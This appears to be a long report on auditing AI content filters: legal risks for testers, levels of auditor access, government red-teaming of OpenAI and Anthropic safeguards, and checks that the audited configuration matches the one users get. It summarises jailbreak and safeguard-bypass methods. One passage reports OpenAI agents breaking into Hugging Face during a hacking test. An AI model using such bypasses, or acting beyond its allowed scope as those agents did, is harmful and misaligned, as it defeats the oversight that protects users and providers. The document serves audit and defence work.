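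Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 address who audits or certifies AI developers. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A register can exclude unqualified auditors and those with conflicts of interest, but it does not give the remaining auditors access to a company's systems. Certification could involve testing filters if the certifying body required it. An auditor should check the current status of both bills before relying on either.

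The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor cannot use it to force a company to give access to its pipeline. The same is true of AI companies' pledges to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. Depending on the terms of their appointment, these evaluators could examine the filters closely, with access to settings and logs, or be limited to reviewing policy documents.

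### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who tests a service without permission has usually accepted terms of service that often forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards. Breaking those terms can expose the researcher to a lawsuit, though the provider is more likely to close the account. A ban can also distort the results. If the provider closes accounts after a certain number of prohibited requests, the researcher may lose access just as the test becomes informative. Opening new accounts to continue weakens the researcher's legal position.

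Computer-misuse law is a more serious threat, but it is hard to apply to filter testing. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also depends on authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with permission to use a computer "exceeds authorized access" by entering parts of it that are off limits, not by using permitted parts for a bad purpose. Typing a forbidden request into one's own account therefore looks less like hacking than extracting other users' files does, though continuing after a ban is riskier.

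The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But its policy concerns security flaws, and a filter's failure to block a fake nude image may not count as one. The policy also does not stop a company from suing the researcher.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The second promise is harder to keep because a careful researcher and an abuser may send identical requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance.

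Companies reasonably object that people caught abusing a service would claim to be researchers. Vetting deals with much of this problem, but it excludes some competent people who have no institution behind them. Even under a generous safe harbour, a company can waive only its own claims, not those of a person whose photograph a tester edits, and it cannot permit a crime.

### Child sexual abuse imagery and the UK's authorised testers

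An auditor who tests whether a system's filters block child sexual abuse imagery may commit a crime if the filters fail and the system produces an image. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that UK law prohibits creating, possessing or distributing such images, even when AI makes them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes this material, warned in IWF (2025) that testers could commit an offence if they inadvertently created a criminal image.

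Providers face the same difficulty with their own products. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. One such method might be to test the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected, so that no images are produced. This test would show which requests the filter stops, but not whether the model would have refused the others or the output filter would have caught the resulting images.

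The UK has created a legal route to direct testing, but it isn't yet clear that anyone can use it. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The section covers testing whether a technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of, prohibited material". That wording is wide enough to include testing a complete service with its filters, as well as a model on its own.

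The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it does not itself authorise anyone. Ministers must first make regulations and then approve individual testers, and no such regulations appear to have been made by the end of 2026. Until ministers have done both, a tester in the UK should assume that the new defence is unavailable. The law firm DWF also cautioned in *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now* that parts of the act depend on further regulations.

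The UK government plans to authorise a small number of organisations, which could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to its announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI and the Home Office are to consult on conditions that would prevent the images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect testers' wellbeing. Under the act, the regulations may provide for fees and make it an offence, punishable with a fine, to break the conditions. A minister promised "rigorous oversight" and a parliamentary vote on the regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

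The scheme would make more testing lawful, but that testing would not necessarily be independent, because ministers would choose the testers and a developer could be authorised to test its own model. Authorisation would give testers a defence against prosecution, but it would not oblige a provider to give the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) access or to publish the IWF's findings.

The defence can cover offences beyond those involving images of children, including creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. An auditor who tests the photo editor from the UK therefore needs legal advice even though the scope statement excludes children, and should get the volunteers' written agreement to the exact edits.

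The act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in the official text of August 2026. It includes a defence for Ofcom's staff and for people assisting Ofcom with its online safety work. A tester working for Ofcom would therefore have a defence that a university researcher without authorisation would lack, but only to this offence.

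### Embedded evaluators or outsiders

People who favour embedded evaluators argue that outsiders cannot answer many important questions, such as which layer stopped a request or how many other blocked requests nearly got through. Someone inside the company can read the settings, question the engineers and notice a weakness before anyone exploits it. Gomez and colleagues add that sharing technical information with outsiders makes leaks more likely, which is a real concern when the information explains how to defeat a filter.

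The objection is that evaluators who depend on the company for workspace, data and perhaps their next contract may soften their findings without being asked. They may also adopt the company's view of which failures are serious. For example, an evaluator who worked only from X's own list of products could have left out Grok, as X's risk reports did. The people who exposed the undressing pictures needed only access to X.

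Outside testers are independent of the company, but they have biases too. A campaign group may publish the ten worst pictures from a thousand attempts, and a newspaper may prefer a shocking example to a reliable failure rate. Outside testers also can't always find the cause of a failure, so a company can easily dismiss the result as a fault it has already fixed. Their methods need the same scrutiny as a paid evaluator's.

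Much of the dispute is about who controls the auditor, which matters more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company. An outside firm that the company chooses, pays and can silence has much more to fear from the company than an embedded evaluator whom a regulator appoints for a fixed term and who has a contractual right to publish. Ofcom's skilled persons come close to that evaluator's independence, but their reports go to Ofcom, which need not publish them in full.

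For the photo editor, the best choice would be an auditor appointed by the regulator and paid by the provider, with access to the filters and logs. Researchers with ordinary accounts should run the same tests without telling the provider when. If the appointed auditor found failures on 0.5% of photographs and the researchers found them on 4%, neither figure could be accepted until someone had explained the difference.

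## What access auditors need

When an appointed auditor and outside researchers measure very different failure rates for the same photo editor, the cause may be in the pipeline. For example, the provider may have set stricter filters for the auditor's account, or the researchers may have found a route that skips a filter. Whether the auditor can identify the cause depends on what the provider lets them see.

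### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. The paper covers AI systems in general, but the terms also suit filters.

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as every user can. For the photo editor, that means uploading a photograph, typing an instruction and receiving a picture or an error message.

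*Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the score a classifier gave the picture, the name of the stage that blocked it or the prompt after the software rewrote it. The amount varies widely by provider. One might reveal only which stage acted, while another might supply the score from every check.

*White-box access* covers the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the internal activations and the architecture. With a classifier's weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a picture would lower the picture's score most, whereas a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. The auditor also has to specify whether they need the weights of the filter, the model or both. A white-box audit of Anthropic's 2026 filter would need both, because part of the filter takes the model's internal activations as input.

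*Outside-the-box access* covers resources around the system, including source code, settings, logs, documents and staff. Casper and colleagues do not list a version of the service without safeguards, but it fits here too because only the provider can supply it and the auditor can use it without seeing any weights.

Extensive access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an auditor who has a model's full weights but can't see the provider's settings may never learn that the provider turned off a filter for some customers.

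### Matching access to the question

| Audit question | Minimum access | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does prohibited output reach users? | Black-box | Ordinary accounts and enough test requests |
| Which stage failed? | Grey-box | Each stage's decision on each request |
| How near the threshold was the score? | Grey-box | The classifier's scores and the threshold |
| Are some accounts exempt? | Outside-the-box | Account settings and lists of exemptions |
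| What would the model produce with the filters off? | Outside-the-box | A copy of the service with the filters disabled |
| Did a fix change the cause or only the reported example? | Outside-the-box, plus new black-box tests | A record of the change, and ideally the old and new versions |

The photo editor's scope statement mostly covers whether prohibited pictures reach users, so an auditor could measure the failure rate from ordinary accounts. But the auditor needs outside-the-box access to know whether a later change to the system has made the result out of date.

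An auditor who doesn't know which stage stopped each request can overlook a weak output filter. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prohibited requests to each of two services, and each delivers 10 prohibited pictures. In service A, the model refuses 980 requests and the output filter stops 10 of the remaining 20. In service B, the model refuses 500 and the filter stops 490 of the remaining 500. Both services have an overall miss rate of 1%, but the filter misses 50% of the requests that reach it in A and 2% in B. If A's provider then installs a model that refuses only 500 of the requests, and the filter still misses half of the rest, 250 prohibited pictures will get through. The real number would probably be lower, since the 20 requests that got past the old model may have been unusually hard to catch, but an auditor who knew only the overall miss rate would have had no warning of the increase.

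Scores show how close each request came to the filter's threshold, which a count of blocked requests does not. If a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks 100 test pictures, the auditor will have more confidence in the blocks if the scores are around 0.95 than if they are around 0.52, because a slight change to the request could push the lower scores under the threshold. Even a high score is no guarantee, since some small changes sharply lower a classifier's score. Results near the threshold are best used to choose what to test next.

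Accounts exempt from a filter are hard to find by sampling. If one account in 1,000 is exempt, an auditor who opens 20 accounts has about a 2% chance of including an exempt one. The provider can find exempt accounts in minutes by searching its settings, though the auditor should watch the search or repeat it.

Auditors who ask for access "with the filters off" should specify whether they want the separate filters disabled or the normal model replaced with a helpful-only one, because the phrase can mean either. Disabling the filters shows what the normal model produces, including its refusals. Replacing the model while leaving the filters on shows what the filters catch when the model refuses nothing, and this test would have revealed Service A's weakness.

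Black-box testing can expose a narrow fix, but a record of what the provider changed would help auditors confirm a thorough one. Suppose a tester reports a bypass and finds that 40 of 50 variations on it also work. The provider announces a repair, and the reported example now fails. If 38 of the variations still work, black-box testing is enough to show that the repair was narrow. If all 50 fail, the provider may have removed the weakness, or it may have blocked only those 50 wordings or the tester's account, and the test results don't show which.

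None of the six questions requires white-box access. Access to the weights is more useful when the auditor wants to know how a very capable attacker might defeat a classifier, or why the classifier gave a particular score.

### How far data can replace access

A provider that refuses to show its model's internals can still offer the auditor more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well extra queries substitute for internal access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a *probe*, a small neural network, to reach the audit's conclusion from the information available to the auditor. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, its number of queries and its size, which they used as their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different data and random starting points.

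At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added a raw score or word probabilities, and each further level added one more internal layer, starting with the one nearest the output. The second and third tasks in the table use a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
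|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of 10,000 parameters or more |
| Detect that a developer gave the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Essential, since the answer alone was no better than guessing | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
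| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

Access made little difference to the first task because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can see the outputs already has the right kind of information and mainly needs more of it.

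In the second task, the simulated developer replaced the true answer with one computed for a similar input that the model had classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. A probe that saw only the answers scored about 0.50, and making it larger or giving it more queries did not help. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the last internal layer added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

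Lie detection fell in between. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. For one model, made by the French company Mistral, extra conversations could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

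None of these tasks was a filter audit. The models in the first two had only five input features, and no probe tried to get past a safeguard or chose its next query based on the last answer, as a red-teamer would. To train their probes, Goyal and colleagues also needed full access and known correct answers, which auditors seldom have. They acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources, but their plots of the trade-offs between resources show the best of the 64 runs, which overstates the probes' typical performance.

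Some of the reasoning probably carries over. A miss rate is a statistic about outputs, like the gap between two groups, so an auditor who wants a more precise miss rate should ask to send more requests before asking for weights. Finding which stage failed is more like the second task. Services A and B deliver the same number of prohibited pictures, and sending each another 10,000 similar requests would not distinguish them.

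The lie detectors also performed much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on some kinds of lie extra access made the detectors worse. An auditor who uses internal signals to build a bypass detector should expect a similar problem, because the detector may learn the peculiarities of known bypasses and miss new ones.

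### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues are more insistent that auditors need deep access. One of their complaints is that black-box testers cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Their other arguments are mainly about finding and repairing rare failures.

An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, because they can use the weights to work out which direction to search in. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of the same method. Attackers have developed inputs on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then used them successfully against closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Attackers can therefore use this method even if a developer withholds a closed model's weights from auditors. Automated white-box searches also find seemingly nonsensical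 strings that defeat a safeguard and that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

Black-box auditing also makes faults harder to repair. A developer who knows only that certain inputs cause failures can do little except train the model on those inputs, which may leave the underlying fault in place. If developers know what a black-box auditor will ask, they can adjust the model's answers to those questions alone.

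Casper and colleagues concede that some of the most effective attacks on language models still come from people writing prompts by hand. They do not claim that access to the weights would let an auditor prove a system safe. Researchers have explained in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but doing the same for a large model remains unsolved.

White-box testing can also reveal failures that hardly any user could cause. The photo editor's scope assumes a persistent user, not an expert, so a failure that the auditor found only by using the weights should not count towards the 1% limit. Such a failure should count for much more in an audit of a filter against biological weapons, where the assumed attacker is an expert.

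The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with worst cases, while Goyal and colleagues found access least useful for estimating an average. A black-box audit is enough to prove that the photo editor fails too often, but it is much weaker evidence that a determined expert could not get past a filter.

### What government testers received in 2025

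When Casper and colleagues wrote, the external audits of leading models that companies had made public gave auditors only black-box access and, at most, limited documentation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave much more access to two government institutes, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers access to prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. It also turned off selected safeguards so the testers could test the others separately, and stopped its system from banning their accounts.

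The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers. Tests of the complete product were especially productive, exposing configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

In its work for OpenAI, CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These findings are not evidence of how well the filters block prohibited content.

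Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test its Constitutional Classifiers before and after release. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the bare model and then adapt it to each added defence. They also received classifier scores, details of the safeguards' architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests that Anthropic's policy prohibits.

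Testers found several classes of weakness, including disguised harmful text and hidden instructions that misled the classifiers. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only the reported method. To check that claim, an auditor would need the old and new designs and fresh attacks of the same class.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says CAISI worked with both companies to find security problems. The exact extent of the access is less certain. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the testers also received training data, but neither company's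 account mentions this.

These accounts are good evidence that well-informed testers find serious faults. They do not show how many of those faults the same testers would have found without special access, because nobody ran that comparison. The companies also did not publish miss rates or the number of failed attacks. The testers had advantages that no attacker has, and OpenAI says some of the failures would be much harder to find without them. OpenAI reports that, by the end of the work, AISI thought anyone developing a universal attack would trigger many warnings and probably be banned. Because bans were switched off during testing, AISI could estimate how many warnings an attacker would trigger, but not how quickly OpenAI would have acted on them.

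### METR's six days at OpenAI

A year later OpenAI gave outsiders access on much narrower terms. In July 2026 a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an inquiry by three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both research organisations that test advanced AI models. They examined the agents' behaviour rather than how well a content filter worked, but a filter audit could easily end up with similar terms.

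| | AISI's safeguard testing, 2025 | METR's inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | May to August, and continuing | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |
| Subject | Safeguards against biological misuse | Seven agreed questions about one incident |
| Main material | Working systems, including prototypes and versions with safeguards removed | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
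| Changes to the system for testing | OpenAI built special configurations | The investigators could not query the main model involved |

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry could cover. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence were out of scope. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI let the investigators describe the general terms of their work and could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100.

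METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the investigators also disclose that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different.

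The inquiry also shows why an auditor should be able to make repeat visits. METR first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The investigators then returned to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again after complaining that the data were incomplete. OpenAI gave them a fuller set on the third visit. An auditor limited to one visit would have had to report on the incomplete set.

Investigators can reconstruct much of what happened from records, but they need the system itself to test why it happened. Goyal and colleagues cite lack of access to the main model as a limitation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For a filter audit, the equivalent of running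 the models would be to replay a failed request through the same version of the pipeline, switching off one stage at a time.

### The companies' objections, and some replies

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to identify which kinds of access carry the most risk in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts with support from Google. Their matrix pairs types of access with threats such as theft, tampering and the bypassing of safeguards, and rates each pair high, medium or low. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

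Every type of access carries some risk, since even someone who can only send queries might collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. The risk is generally lowest for querying a model and seeing evaluation results, and highest for changing its internals. Filter audits can mostly avoid the riskiest access, because auditors can answer most questions about filters from signals, settings and records.

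Turning the filters off is an exception, because Hurel and colleagues group changes to safety controls with the most dangerous type of access. The provider can reduce the risk by turning the filters off itself, on a separate copy of the system that the auditor can query but not alter.

The ratings are rough estimates, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical. The matrix also leaves out access by regulators. More importantly, it includes the risks of granting access but not the failures an auditor would miss without access, so a company could use the matrix to justify refusing almost any request.

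The most familiar objection to giving auditors access is that it could expose trade secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They reply that financial auditors routinely see confidential information under contracts that punish leaks, and that staff who leave for a competitor may reveal more than an auditor would. Auditors can also work on site, where Brundage and colleagues suggest either showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary is a poor substitute if the company controls the system that writes it, so the auditor should at least compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

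Theft of the weights is a stronger objection, because a thief could run the model without its separate filters and train away its refusals. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend recorded sessions, passwords that expire automatically, and environments that block file exports. Forgotten accounts and stolen passwords make every type of access riskier, so closing an auditor's account on time matters even for a modest audit.

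An auditor can also work remotely through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, running almost any analysis over a controlled connection while the weights stay on the provider's servers. They warn that some results could still let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, and suggest a procedure for deciding disputes over particular requests. Designing a connection that is both flexible and secure remains difficult, so a supervised room at the company may be better for the most intrusive tests.

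Auditing a photo editor requires particular care with privacy, because its logs may contain intimate pictures of people who never agreed to appear in them. An auditor can often do without the pictures. Casper and colleagues mention giving the auditor a mock model and mock data on which to develop a test, then running the finished test on the real ones. The auditor could receive only totals, such as the number of uploads that skipped a filter. But totals are not enough to check whether a classifier labelled a picture correctly, so someone has to look at a sample, preferably under supervision and with faces hidden where the question allows it.

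An audit could also leak working bypasses. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access for red teams and agreed procedures for disclosure. The auditor can disclose in stages, first giving the provider the full details, then informing the regulator, and publishing the class of bypass and the failure rate once the provider has had time to make repairs. The contract should set a date after which the auditor can publish the general finding even if the provider has fixed nothing, because otherwise a slow repair would keep the failure secret. The provider should be able to remove the wording of a bypass from the public version, but not the fact that it worked.

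## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

An auditor can choose good test requests and grade the results correctly but still describe a system that hardly anyone uses. The tested copy may have had a stricter filter than the public app, or the provider may have changed a threshold the day after the test. Even the photo editor's narrow scope statement covers four combinations of platform (website or app) and account (free or paid), and the provider can change any of them without renaming the product.

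### One name, several configurations

Grok's image feature has run on at least three models under the same product name. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the feature used another company's model in August 2024, xAI's own Aurora from December 2024 and Grok Imagine from July 2025. A company can also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

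Filters can also differ between accounts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI varies its enforcement thresholds between products. It may move an account that looks risky into "a more restrictive blocking configuration", and it gives approved security professionals access to capabilities that it blocks for others. An auditor who sends hundreds of prohibited requests from one account could therefore trigger stricter filtering partway through the test.

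Providers' published results may come from tests run without any of the product's filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that its results come from an offline setting except where noted. For a related model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI evaluated the base model "without system-level safeguards". Such results can show how often the model refuses, but not what users of the finished product see.

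### What to record before testing

The auditor should fix the following record before the first test request and check it again after the last:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, not just the public name |
| Filters | Version of each filter, and whether it is on |
| Thresholds | The blocking score for each category of harm |
| System prompt | Full text, and any software that rewrites prompts |
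| Product | Website, app or programming interface, with the app's version |
| Region | Country of the account and of the internet connection |
| Account | Free or paid, stated age, exemptions and earlier warnings |
| Time | Start and end of each session, with the time zone |

An auditor with black-box access can fill in the last four rows, apart from hidden exemptions, but needs information from the provider for the first four. A provider that wants to keep its settings secret can instead supply a hash, or fingerprint, of the settings file. Matching hashes from before and after the test show that the file was the same both times, but not that the service was using it.

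The auditor can also look for changes by sending the same control requests every day. The hypothetical filter described earlier stopped 97% of prohibited edits at a threshold of 0.5 and 80% at 0.9. If the provider raised the threshold from the first value to the second, the result would change for 17% of prohibited edits but only 2.9% of permitted ones. Twenty prohibited control requests would have about a 98% chance of including at least one changed result (1 − 0.83²⁰), compared with 44% for 20 permitted requests. Generators also vary between attempts, so the auditor should first repeat each control request several times to measure how much its result normally varies.

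### The test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

In 2026 a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The institute was testing whether people could get past OpenAI's safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. These included the model's own refusals and a two-stage filter like Anthropic's, in which a fast classifier passed material about cybersecurity to a reasoning model that blocked high-risk answers.

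AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but says AISI could not verify how well the final configuration worked because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI does not explain what the issue was.

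The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and it would be wrong to cite it as the time needed to defeat GPT-5.5 at launch. AISI had not confirmed the repair, so the final version might have resisted for weeks or failed within an hour.

OpenAI also ran campaigns with outside red-teamers, and reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This is useful evidence about the launch version, but blocking known attacks is easier than resisting new ones. The result also covers only jailbreaks from those campaigns, which OpenAI describes separately from AISI's work.

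A short comparison before the main test might have caught the problem. The provider and the auditor could send the same 50 requests to the public service and the auditor's copy, then compare which stage acted on each request. A missing filter would show up within minutes, though a slightly wrong threshold might not. The agreement should give the auditor time to retest if the first copy is faulty. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failed check, because readers would otherwise have assumed that AISI had tested the repairs.

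### Grok's uneven restrictions

In January 2026, users could reach Grok through three products that looked alike but had different restrictions. The Grok account on X replied in public threads, "Grok on X" was a chatbot inside the social network, and "Standalone Grok" had its own website and app. The table combines what xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada with X's public statement, as quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

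| Product | 8 January | 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account | Block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people; images for paying subscribers only | Block on editing real people into revealing clothing; no images of real people in bikinis or underwear where illegal |
| Grok on X | Neither restriction | Block on sexualised deepfakes; the same geoblock |
| Standalone Grok | Neither restriction | Block on sexualised deepfakes |

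X's quoted statement did not promise to restrict standalone Grok. On 9 January, users of the standalone app could still make pictures without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot noted that the subscription rule stopped free users only when they replied publicly to the Grok account. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app.

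In late December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the social network, but clicking it took the user to Standalone Grok's website. An auditor who recorded the product as "X" would have attributed the result to the wrong filters.

The available tests suggest that the restrictions worked unevenly. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the sampled images from the Grok account showed people in minimal clothing around the new year, compared with under 10% on 13–14 January. The group also found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. This appears to conflict with xAI's claim to have restricted Standalone Grok on 14 January, but the group's summary, published on 20 January, does not date those tests, so some may have come before the restriction.

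*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, compares Grok's iPhone app, website and account on X. The testers used free and paid plans, set up accounts for ages 13 to 17, and tried the app with true and false ages. They also switched Kids Mode on and off. The testing ran from November 2025 to 22 January 2026.

Grok's website did not ask for the user's age, while the app asked but accepted any answer. The Grok account on X allowed more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app. However, AI Forensics found that explicit pictures were worse on the website and app than on X. An auditor therefore can't test only one product, because the one with the loosest restrictions depends on the type of harm.

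Common Sense Media also found that it was "still relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from a free account after the new restrictions. But the assessment gives no failure rate and does not link this finding to any one of the three products. Since xAI said that only paying subscribers could make images through the Grok account, the deepfakes may have come from another product, or the subscription rule may have failed. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because the assessment puts X's restriction on 15 January and describes Grok's behaviour "as of January 16", although testing continued for another six days. A log of the product, account and time of each request would have settled both questions.

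In March X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not said how many violations there were before the cut, and that xAI had supplied no figures at all for Standalone Grok. In June he concluded that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective. They agreed to an annual independent third-party audit of all three products that includes statistics on effectiveness. Naming the products prevents the companies from leaving one out, as xAI did when its privacy assessment did not separately cover the Grok account.

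Differences between countries have since grown. By October 2026 the company had stopped UK-based users of Standalone Grok from generating pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Routing a connection through the UK is an imperfect substitute for testing there, because a provider may also use a payment card or phone number to work out where a customer lives.

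### Tests of a model's identity

An auditor who suspects that a provider has swapped the model can compare the provider's outputs with those of a trusted reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach for text in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems many times and uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Individual answers need not match, because language models choose words partly at random. The researchers released a million model outputs for developing such tests. They left image generators to future work, so the method would need adapting for the photo editor.

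*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. At one, answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test compares only the sampled outputs.

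Equality testing can easily miss a change to a filter setting. For example, if the provider stops blocking a category of prohibited pictures, the answers to mathematics questions stay the same. The auditor can improve the test by including prohibited requests, especially ones that scored near the filter's threshold, and counting a block as an output. But the auditor would also need a reference copy of the whole pipeline, which normally only the provider can supply.

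Cryptographic proofs offer stronger evidence about the model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the provider first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. While answering each request, the server records the scores from which it chose each word and sends the user a hash of them. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks the provider to prove where an answer came from only after receiving it. The provider then runs the committed model on the same request and answer, and proves how far the new scores differ from the recorded ones. Small differences are rounding errors, but large ones suggest a different model or less precise arithmetic.

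In experiments on open models, the check caught between 42% and 99% of individual answers from a smaller substitute model, depending on the model and the questions. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers produced with less precise arithmetic. The auditor can make up for a low detection rate by checking more answers. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of at least one detection. If the provider cheats on only one request in 1,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 requests for the same chance.

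Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues say the method does not depend on trusted hardware, although their prototype ran the proofs in a protected area of a processor.

The proof covers only the model that produced the answer, so every proof could still pass if a provider switched off a separate output filter and left the model unchanged. In principle, the provider could commit to its classifiers, thresholds and system prompt, then prove that each request had gone through them. Guo and colleagues did not test this. For now, an auditor worried about a filter setting will learn more from control requests and configuration records than from either identity test.

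### When the provider recognises the auditor

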